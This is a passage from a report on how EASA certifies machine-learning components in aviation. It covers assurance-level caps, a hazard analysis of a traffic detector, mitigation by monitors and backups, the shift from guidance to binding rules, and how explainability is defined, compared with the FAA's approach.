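EASA limits where companies can use learned components, whatever explanations they supply. At first, it will accept components trained on labelled data only at assurance Level C or below, on the same A-to-E scale as DO-178C. It will accept components that learn from unlabelled data only at Level D. EASA has little operational experience with its guidance, and some of the most demanding objectives don't yet have an accepted way to show compliance.

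EASA does not let companies lower the assurance level of items within a learned component. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part because an independent part protects against its failure.

The hazard analysis by Cima and colleagues, which assessed what would happen if their traffic detector stopped working, shows how much these limits could exclude.

| Situation | Severity |
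|---|---|
| The system warns the crew that it has failed | minor |
| No warning, and no aircraft on a collision course | major |
| No warning, with an aircraft on a collision course | hazardous |
| The same on an autonomous aircraft | catastrophic |

Hazardous failures normally call for Level B and catastrophic failures for Level A, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at either level. The table also shows the value of detecting a failure. If the crew knows the detector has been lost, the loss is only a minor problem, because pilots can go back to looking for traffic themselves.

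If engineers cannot open the "AI black box" far enough to fully meet EASA's objectives for learning assurance and explainability, the company must consider whether the remaining risk requires "safety risk mitigation", an additional layer of protection. For example, a monitor could check the network's output and switch to a conventional backup if the output looks wrong, or the crew might be able to turn the learned function off. A system is more likely to need such protection if it has more authority or a more critical function.

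Mitigation can make up for some missing explanations or learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethical assessment. EASA therefore does not require a full explanation for approval. This fits the view that justified trust can come from several kinds of evidence, although EASA allows less critical uses when the evidence is incomplete.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how the systems reach decisions. Taken literally, this could exclude a large neural network even if it had an excellent test record and an independent backup. But the association also wants AI to meet the same standards as other aviation systems, and those standards do not require pilots to understand every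 component.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules this work for 2024 to 2027. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15. EASA planned to base the rules on Issue 02.

The proposal sets general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's comments in Halldale, these include explainability, human oversight and technical robustness. The proposal also keeps an initial limit on criticality and prohibits safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Engineers can retrain a model, but only outside operations, and they must introduce the new version through a controlled process.

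A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026, but a list of recent work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference includes only the first.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which it describes as completing the technical scope of the current roadmap (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, systems based on logic and stored knowledge, and advanced automation in which the user may be remote or absent. Development explainability matters more for advanced automation because there may be no pilot on board to use an explanation to correct a mistake.

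EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the technical detail, such as how to define a model's operating conditions. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting the main one, ARP6983/ED-324. Until a standard sets out accepted methods, a company may know which objective it must meet but still have to persuade the regulator that its evidence is sufficient.

EASA's first roadmap, from 2020, made explainability a separate "building block". Issue 02 split it up, moving explanations for engineers into AI assurance and explanations for users into human factors. The proposed regulation would give explainability more legal weight by including it in a binding framework rather than voluntary guidance.

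The meaning of explainability may be changing too. Issue 02 defined it as the ability to give people suitable information about how a system produces its results. In the conference paper, EASA (2026) describes "transparency and explainability" as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A good manual could provide much of this without explaining individual decisions. The conference paper is only a summary, so the new wording does not prove that EASA has lowered its requirements, but it is consistent with the many Issue 02 objectives on a system's limits and performance.

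The US regulator, the FAA, has explored an approach that does not make explainability a separate goal. Besides innocuity, the proposed certification principles that Delseny and colleagues summarise require intent (the requirements capture what the system should do) and correctness (the system meets those requirements). Under these principles, a company could use an explanation or other evidence, such as tests with people in dark coats, to help show that its runway detector has no harmful dependence on jackets. Under EASA's guidance, the company would also have to address the explainability objectives, and consider extra protection if it could not fully meet them.
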